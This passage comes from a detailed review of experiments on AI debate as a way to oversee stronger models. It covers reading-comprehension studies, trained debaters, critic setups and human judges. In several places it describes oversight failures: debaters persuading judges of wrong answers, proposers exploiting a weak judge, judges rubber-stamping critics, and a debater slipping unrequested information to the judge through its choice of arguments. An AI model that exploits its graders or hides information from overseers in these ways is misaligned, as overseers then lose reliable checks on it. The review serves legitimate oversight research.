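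A correct verdict is not a complete guarantee either, because a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use that choice to convey information the judge did not ask for, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. This matters most when people read the debates and less when a released model only states its answer.

### An attempt to train the prover-estimator game

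Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the 2025 rules on language models. They started both the proposer and the critic from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained them on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The proposer broke down the claim that a given answer was correct, the critic estimated probabilities, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The critic learned to match its estimates to the judge's labels, and the proposer learned through GRPO.

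Neither the critic nor the proposer improved much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's average reward remained mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that agents "converge to degenerate strategies" because of a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, not merely a lack of scale.

Their measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. The proposer's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so the proposer had barely changed and had not converged to any strategy, degenerate or otherwise. Guan and Hou observe that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same. The schedule may be part of the reason, because training ran for up to 100 iterations and updated the proposer only every fifth one, which allows about 20 updates.

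The models also could not reliably do what the theorem requires of an honest proposer, which is to break a claim down soundly and know the answers to its parts. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the original claim, and the critic's estimates stayed near 50% even though it was given the passage. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model also showed no clear learning, but it completed only 120 iterations in four days. Guan and Hou list shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and they did not test whether the game prevents obfuscation. Their experiment shows that the protocol did not train small models with modest resources, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable model would reach the equilibrium.

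Researchers who favor debate acknowledge that this question is open. UK AISI, the government institute behind the safety case sketch, published the *Debate Sequence*, a series of posts that aimed to combine theory about training equilibria with evidence from training. In June 2026 Irving and colleagues announced Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, and wrote that a method like debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. They said that some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to converge to safe behaviour, but that no such proof exists for neural networks and they do not expect to provide one. They hope instead to prove results under stated assumptions about training, and to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

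The missing proof matters a great deal for using debate to guarantee safety. It is a weaker explanation for why developers have not adopted debate, because RLHF and RLVR became routine without one.

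## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Most of the early evidence that debate can help a judge comes from QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Guan and Hou later used for training. The experiments mainly used its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long, and questions that people tended to get wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but right after reading it properly. One side argues for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. In most of these studies the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot, a setup researchers call *information asymmetry*.

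### Arguments that did not help

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. For some questions they also saw the excerpts, and for others both the excerpts and the arguments.

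The excerpts helped, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some because they found them too misleading.

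The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the false claims. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results gave no sign that debate helped. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

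### Hiding the story from the judge

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed the experiment in three ways. Judges could not read the story and saw only the parts the debaters quoted. Judges could also question the debaters, and they decided when the debate ended, so a debater always had to expect another reply. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

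With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and some participants changed in between.

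When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges found the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when a human did. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the consultant is wrong. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, since 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans.

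Michael and colleagues inferred that debate would become more useful as models got better at arguing and deceiving. This was a reasonable guess, but it rested on comparing one group of people with one model.

### Anthropic's trained debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported an early attempt to train debaters for this task. In earlier debates at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now made a single statement without seeing the other's. Both debaters were the same version of Claude 2. A judge model gave each answer a raw score, called a logit, and each debater's reward was the score of its own answer minus the score of the other. If the judge scored answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the argument for A received a reward of +0.8 and the argument for B received −0.8.

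Reinforcement learning made the debaters more convincing, and later versions beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same answers but shown no arguments, stayed at about 67%. So the first judge had learned something about assessing arguments, not just about guessing answers from a question's wording.

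But the improvement required known answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Radhakrishnan looked at whether stronger debaters made the judge more accurate and found no strong effect. He suspected that the models were not yet capable enough, and he thought the biggest obstacle to better results was the lack of more tasks and data.

### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the effect that Radhakrishnan had looked for, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They produced their strongest debaters through best-of-N sampling rather than training. In this method, a model writes several arguments and a second model, prompted to think like the judge, picks the most convincing. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with 16 attempts at each argument. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program checked every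 quote against the story and marked whether it was genuine.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures for human judges in consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models and gave each debater an Elo rating. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The judge was more accurate when copies of a highly rated debater argued with each other than when weaker debaters did. The ratings depend only on who wins, so a developer could in principle use them to improve debaters without knowing any answers. More persuasive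 consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate.

The contrast with consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because a less gullible model judge would have made consultancy a harder baseline to beat. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Since half of the consultants defend a wrong answer, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time.

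### Training against a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues built such a judge by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts people gave in the two previous human studies, including how confident each person was. They wanted the judge to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time.

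The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, modified to read a whole story. It first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The researchers then trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. DPO is easier to run than the reinforcement learning described earlier because it can learn from stored comparisons.

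To produce the comparisons, the model debated a copy of itself. On each of the chosen debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer, and the debate continued separately from each. After two turns, this gave four complete debates for the judge to score. Each opening speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the two debates that followed it. For example, if the judge's confidence was 70% and 60% after the first opening speech, and 50% and 40% after the second, the speeches would score 0.65 and 0.45.

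Standard DPO would record only that the first speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, through the formula

P = σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In the example, the model learns to prefer the first speech with a strength of about 80%. If the scores had been 0.47 and 0.45, the strength would have been about 53%, so a trivial difference would have had little influence.

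Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts, a small but statistically significant gain. Neither the judge nor the debaters had received correct answers during the DPO stage. Training a consultant the same way produced no such improvement.

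There were also signs that the debater had learned more than its judge's quirks. It quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The correlation between win rates with the trained judge and win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.98 for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants.

### How much the opponent contributed

A debate gives the judge a case for each answer as well as an opponent's objections. Arnesen and colleagues separated these benefits with two stronger baselines. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately and the program averages the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table gives the judge's accuracy across all stages of training. A question counts as easy if the debater, before DPO training, chose the correct side when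 given the choice.

| What the judge reads | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points, but 7 of those come from hearing and comparing both sides, and only 2 from training the debaters against each other and letting them reply. The replies may contribute less than 2 points, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Khan and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not help model judges. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation, the central mechanism of the 2018 proposal, had no visible role in the judge's decisions.

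The results are more encouraging on the hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with almost nothing on the easy ones. If debate is most useful where the model tends to be wrong, a small average gain could understate its value. But the hard group contains only about 150 questions, so the lead amounts to five or six questions.

### Why a developer could discount these results

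These experiments gave developers little they could use when training models for release. The judge lacked the evidence only because the experimenters withheld it, whereas a developer that wanted to grade answers about a story would let the grader read it. When Khan and colleagues let their model judge read the stories, it was right 92.5% of the time, far more often than with debate.

Much of the benefit may also have come from the debaters finding relevant passages for a judge who could not look for them. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotes or the arguments from the debate. Their model judge did worse without quotes. It did best with quotes alone, because any free text helped the dishonest side. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes. A search tool that returned the best passages for each answer might have helped the judge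 at least as much as a debate did.

Retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. It also matters who chooses the quotes. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, and this contributed to 52% of judges' errors in human consultancies. An opponent has a reason to find that passage, but double consultancy also provides most of this advantage.

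The advantage also weakens when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit when judges could skim the story, although their debates were also shorter and less interactive than later ones. Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting a single model on all but TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reported mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites their warning that hidden text and verified quotes limit how well QuALITY can test the theory.

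Another difficulty is that assigning sides removes the incentive that the 2018 game gives a debater to stop choosing false answers. Parrish, Michael, Radhakrishnan, Khan and Arnesen all assigned sides in their experiments. Michael and colleagues did this to guarantee that every debate had one right and one wrong answer. This is sensible for testing a judge, but in training it means that one debater must always defend something false. Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs of speeches in each round of training. Half of the pairs compared two defences of a wrong answer, and none compared a speech for the right answer with a speech for the wrong one. The model therefore learned to argue better for whichever answer it was assigned, but nothing in this data taught it to choose the right one.

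The study's one measure of what the model would choose for itself comes from before DPO training, when the debater picked the correct side 66% of the time. The researchers used this figure only to sort questions by difficulty, but a developer would want to know whether debate training raised it. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael acknowledged that researchers had not yet shown such a gain. He expected a competitive result to require the kind of investment developers had put into RLHF.

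Assigning debaters a side can also make a weak experiment look successful. Khan and colleagues found that on many datasets, models assigned a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out their own mistakes, probably because RLHF had trained them to be honest. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is always right, but concessions can't help the judge when the model doesn't know which answer is false. QuALITY reduced the problem because a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer.

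Finally, few of the tasks for which developers need better rewards involve choosing between two fixed answers, one of which is correct. Two drafts of a policy report may both contain mistakes, and the reward has to push the model towards a better report than either. Michael said that researchers had not sufficiently explored the problem of choosing between two wrong answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the tests had clearly right and wrong answers, whereas many real questions require nuance.

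### Hidden evidence as a stand-in for expertise

Michael and colleagues defend hiding the story from the judge because people may one day have to judge systems that know far more than they do. A judge who has not read the story is in a similar position, and the experimenters can still check the verdict. Khan and colleagues add that if the judge knows as much as the debaters, it can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, so the experiment may show little about debate. Hiding the text also lets researchers use the strongest available model as the judge, instead of a weaker one that might not follow the arguments.

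This defence is strong for some of the work that developers now want to grade. An AI agent may read thousands of files before it reports what caused a fault. A human reviewer could not read them all, and much of the job is finding the few lines that contradict the report. The retrieval objection is much weaker here, because retrieval is what the judge needs. Judges in the human debates usually reached the right answer after seeing very little of the story, which is encouraging. But a 5,000-word story is a small test, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

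The comparison is weaker when the judge lacks something other than a document. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debaters have to be better than the judge in some respect. He said that in these tests they had more knowledge, but that on other tasks the advantage could be in reasoning or a practical skill such as wiring a house. An accurate quotation from a proof will not much help a judge who cannot follow the proof. Models also know many things they cannot quote from any source. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

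Khan and colleagues also tested debate with a judge that was less capable than the debaters, rather than less informed. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks that included MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with no hidden text. It did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments, and recommended repeating the experiment with the next generation of models.

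## Experiments in which a model judge sees the whole problem

A grader in ordinary RLAIF can read both the question and the answer, and debate has to improve on that grader to be worth using. The reading experiments could not show whether it does, because their judges could not read the story. In other experiments, the judge is a model that sees everything the debaters see, so its only disadvantage is being weaker than they are.

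### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a large comparison on nine tasks, six of which let the judge see the whole problem. Those six covered mathematics, logic, academic knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images. The other three hid an article from the judge, as the QuALITY experiments had. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). Every question had two answer options, one of them correct.

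Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat direct judging, in which the judge answered alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the article helped more. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that they could learn little about overseeing stronger models from a judge as strong as the debaters. They put most weight on the two judges of intermediate strength, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which debate helped slightly or not at all.

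They also suspected that developers' fine-tuning had prepared the judges to answer questions but not to weigh debates, so training them to judge might reveal a larger benefit. That may be true, but using much newer models has not reliably produced one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Eight model judges each chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, the only statistically significant gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of significance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

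Most of the larger judges already knew the facts, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers also gave some judges a false belief about the topic in their instructions. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. They did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters, and their instructions may have confused the judges by asking them both to hold a belief and to revise it for good reasons.

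### What debate should be compared with

In the 2024 study, debate outperformed consultancy more consistently than it did any other baseline, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. A fairer baseline is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Kenton and colleagues compared it with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen anyway and the other defends the alternative. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The judge caught many more of the wrong answers in open debate, but also rejected more of the right ones. On these tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both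 methods, and the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

These results look disappointing if the aim is an accurate judge, but better if the aim is to stop a model from learning its own mistakes, because a judge that accepts everything the model believes gives it no reason to change. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) extend this point in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* to argue against using judge accuracy at all. They imagine a judge that believes whatever answer the model chooses to defend. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without overseeing anything. If the experimenter instead chose at random which answer the model defended, the same judge would be right half the time.

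They propose measuring how much better the model does by telling the truth:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that it gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29, and the model gains a little by being honest. The judge that believes everything scores zero. The harsh judge described earlier, which gave right solutions three votes in eight and wrong ones one vote in eight, would score about 1.1, even though its majority vote rejected every solution. The score is therefore closer to what matters in training than judge accuracy is.

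In a trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues on 100 questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored highest of the methods tested. Consultancy scored lower than a baseline that rewarded the model for agreeing with the judge's own unaided opinion. This gives some reason to think that part of the earlier studies' enthusiasm for debate came from comparing it with such a weak method, although the trial was small and used only one judge. Its dishonest arguments also came from models told to argue for a false answer, and a model that had practised lying for reward might be more convincing.

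### Code, puzzles and mathematics

In May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues made a comparison closer to the choice a developer faces. In debate, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both may then make further speeches before a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. In direct judging, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, as a plain RLAIF grader would.

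The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong.

They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts too much. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, it is 60% accurate but cannot tell good solutions from bad. The F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one class of solutions:

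F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the class of right solutions, TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, because it never identifies a wrong one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, here 0.375. A judge that accepted 54 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.83.

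In May, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference on the other two. The 7-point lead was for the stronger Qwen pairing on code, where a simpler prompt for the judge raised the consultancy score and cut debate's lead from 14 points to 7. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairings.

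| Task | Debater / judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
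| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate compares less favourably with direct judging than with consultancy. It beat consultancy significantly on five of the eight pairings, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But on that pairing the judge did just as well with no arguments as with debate, and debate beat consultancy only because the proposer's defence made the judge perform worse. Debate had a clear lead over direct judging on four pairings, all with the more capable models. On those four, a single critique produced nearly all of debate's gain or slightly exceeded it.

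In the May experiments, where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. Elasky and colleagues argue that this is the more valuable kind of improvement, because rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds reward. This is a little too simple, because an algorithm such as GRPO compares attempts with one another and so would make a wrongly rejected solution less likely. If a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, cutting either error rate by ten percentage points widens the gap in average reward by the same amount.

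If a judge always accepts wrong solutions of a certain kind, the model can learn to produce that kind every time as training continues. Wrongful rejections cannot become more common in this way, because training makes rejected solutions rarer.

### Whether the judge checks the critic or copies it

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between their pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. A debater that is better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough, because all five original pairings had one.

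To test the second condition, they checked the judges' written reasoning for signs that a judge had worked through the problem itself. Where debate helped, judges had done this in at least 78% of the correct verdicts reviewed. On code, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The weaker Qwen judge showed a similar but smaller decline.

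These conditions are only a hypothesis, since the experiment had just five pairings. Both held or both failed in every pairing, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models. The June results also cast doubt on how much checking the better judges did. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

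If so, a developer might get much the same benefit by having the stronger model grade solutions itself. The reason to keep a weaker judge is for protection in case the stronger model is not trustworthy. These experiments could not test that protection, because nobody had trained the critic to win and it was free to agree with the proposer.

A commenter on the June post objected to letting the critic choose its side, writing that the design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that research on overseeing stronger models needs to test real opposition. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They had given the critic this choice to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they hope to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one. A developer might be happy with a better grader, but its success supports the 2018 proposal only indirectly.

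The use of macro-F1 made little difference to the result, though the same commenter worried that it favours debate because it gives a higher score to a judge whose guesses are evenly divided than to one that guesses "right" nearly every time. For the stronger Qwen pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated that random guessing would score 0.498 at the debate judge's rate of acceptance and 0.487 at the consultancy judge's, a difference of about one point, which cannot explain a gap of 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on that pairing and by about 11 on each of the puzzle pairings.

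Extra compute does not seem to explain the gain on code either, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. But every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may share blind spots that a critic from another developer would expose.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

None of these experiments rewarded the debaters for winning. Best-of-N sampling can imitate some of the pressure to win without changing a model's weights. Kenton and colleagues tried a simple version in 2024, in which a model picked the most persuasive of four attempts at each argument. This did not substantially change the judge's accuracy, and they called this result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

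In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a more thorough version that put pressure on each side separately and measured proposer accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, for longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was right, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score. Judging cost about $3 per question.

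The procedure approximates a game in which the proposer looks for the solution a that maximises

min over c of J(a, c)

where c is a critique and J is the judge's score after reading both. The researchers worked from the inside outwards. For each solution, they calculated its average score if the critic drew a few critiques at random and submitted the most damaging. They then calculated how often the proposer would be right if it drew a few solutions and submitted the one with the highest of these scores. Larger draws make a player stronger, and the researchers could vary them without generating any more text.

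A small invented example shows what the critic contributes:

| Solution | Score with no critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critique | Worst critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Without a critic, the proposer scores higher by submitting the wrong solution. An ordinary critique is enough to make the right solution score higher. Choosing the most damaging critique lowers both scores but doesn't change their order, so the proposer still submits the right solution.

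Arcadia Alignment found much the same pattern on 28 questions chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong. They covered programming, an earlier set of ARC puzzles and proofs in the language Lean. On the programming questions with no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a clear case of judge overoptimisation. Adding a critic that was only prompted reversed the decline in accuracy, and also helped on the Lean proofs. Strengthening the critic through best-of-10 selection made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

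Rebuttals had a less consistent effect, raising accuracy on programming and puzzles, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but lowering it on the proofs. The researchers also tested whether letting the proposer think for longer would use the extra text better than debate. It did on the proofs, but debate did better on programming and puzzles.

In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging critique had a minimal effect, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging several independent judgments from a noisy judge, which does not require an opponent who is trying to win.

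The finding that stronger critics gave no further improvement is less certain than the finding that adding a critic helps. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that they could not have detected small improvements with their samples, and that the prompted critic may already have been good enough to leave little room for a better one. Their critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before reaching a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by then. The stronger critic did help on five of ten programming questions, which the researchers attribute to its ability to calculate a counterexample.

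One of their examples is less reassuring than they suggest. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample. For a star with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. A weak critique gave the true value as 6 and concluded that the formula had passed the test, and the judge rated the solution 59% likely to be right. A stronger critique put the value at 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point and then four on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a confident calculation that was wrong, and a critic trained on such verdicts could learn to state calculations confidently whether or not they are correct.

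### Varying the pressure in the pixel experiment

An August 2026 rerun of the 2018 pixel experiment shows the effect of optimisation more exactly. The judge, a small neural network, sees four of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the named answer. The experimenters controlled the players' strength by having them choose at random from their best k options. A player always makes the best move it can find when k is 1, and moves at random when k covers every option.

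The first judge was trained on random squares and not updated afterwards. As the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points, because it was learning to find unusual combinations of squares that misled the judge. In debate, the proposer's accuracy stayed roughly level, and at full strength the proposer was between 4.8 and 22.9 points more accurate than the consultant.

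Debate is supposed to provide this protection against an exploitable judge. But it never beat a player with no skill at choosing squares by more than 2.9 points. Playing without skill amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. The opponent mostly kept the proposer from exploiting the judge's mistakes and did little to help the judge recognise harder images. Arcadia Alignment got a similar benefit from averaging critiques.

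Debate's lead disappeared when the experimenters trained the judge on the squares the players chose. On handwritten digits, with a judge that was given the proposer's answer, consultancy produced the right answer 94.4% of the time and the best version of debate did so 94.1% of the time. Once the judge had adapted to selective evidence, adding an opponent no longer helped. This suggests that for developers, retraining the grader could replace debate, as it did in the work by Ye and Benton, if someone can supply correct answers to retrain it on.

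Results from the pixel game may understate how well debate can work elsewhere. Random squares from an image are usually informative, but random lines from a long report would rarely settle a question about it. Because the players could not explain anything, the judge also got no help with reasoning it could not have done itself, and the complexity argument for debate depends on that help.

### What a frozen critic leaves out

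In the language-model experiments, most of the measured gain comes from one independent critique. Adding more speeches or selecting the critic more carefully helps little on average. A developer could reasonably try the cheaper arrangement first, in which one model generates an answer, another criticises it, and the grader sees both.

Results from best-of-N sampling do not show whether the arrangement would work in training. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one question and reuse it on thousands of others, but best-of-N sampling cannot, because it chooses among answers to one question at a time. A proposer in training might learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, just as it learns what a fixed judge tends to accept. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that preliminary training runs with frozen critics did no better than plain RLAIF, which is some evidence against freezing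 the critic to save compute.

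## Human judges with beliefs and biases of their own

The judge in the 2018 proposal is a person. A model may deliver most of the verdicts, but it learns from human verdicts, so much depends on how well people judge debates. The reading experiments probably made people look like better judges than they are, because nobody has an opinion about a science fiction story they haven't read. Several recent studies have tested judges who already had opinions about the topic, such as vaccines, or about how far to trust a chatbot.

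### Judges who start with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge answered, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

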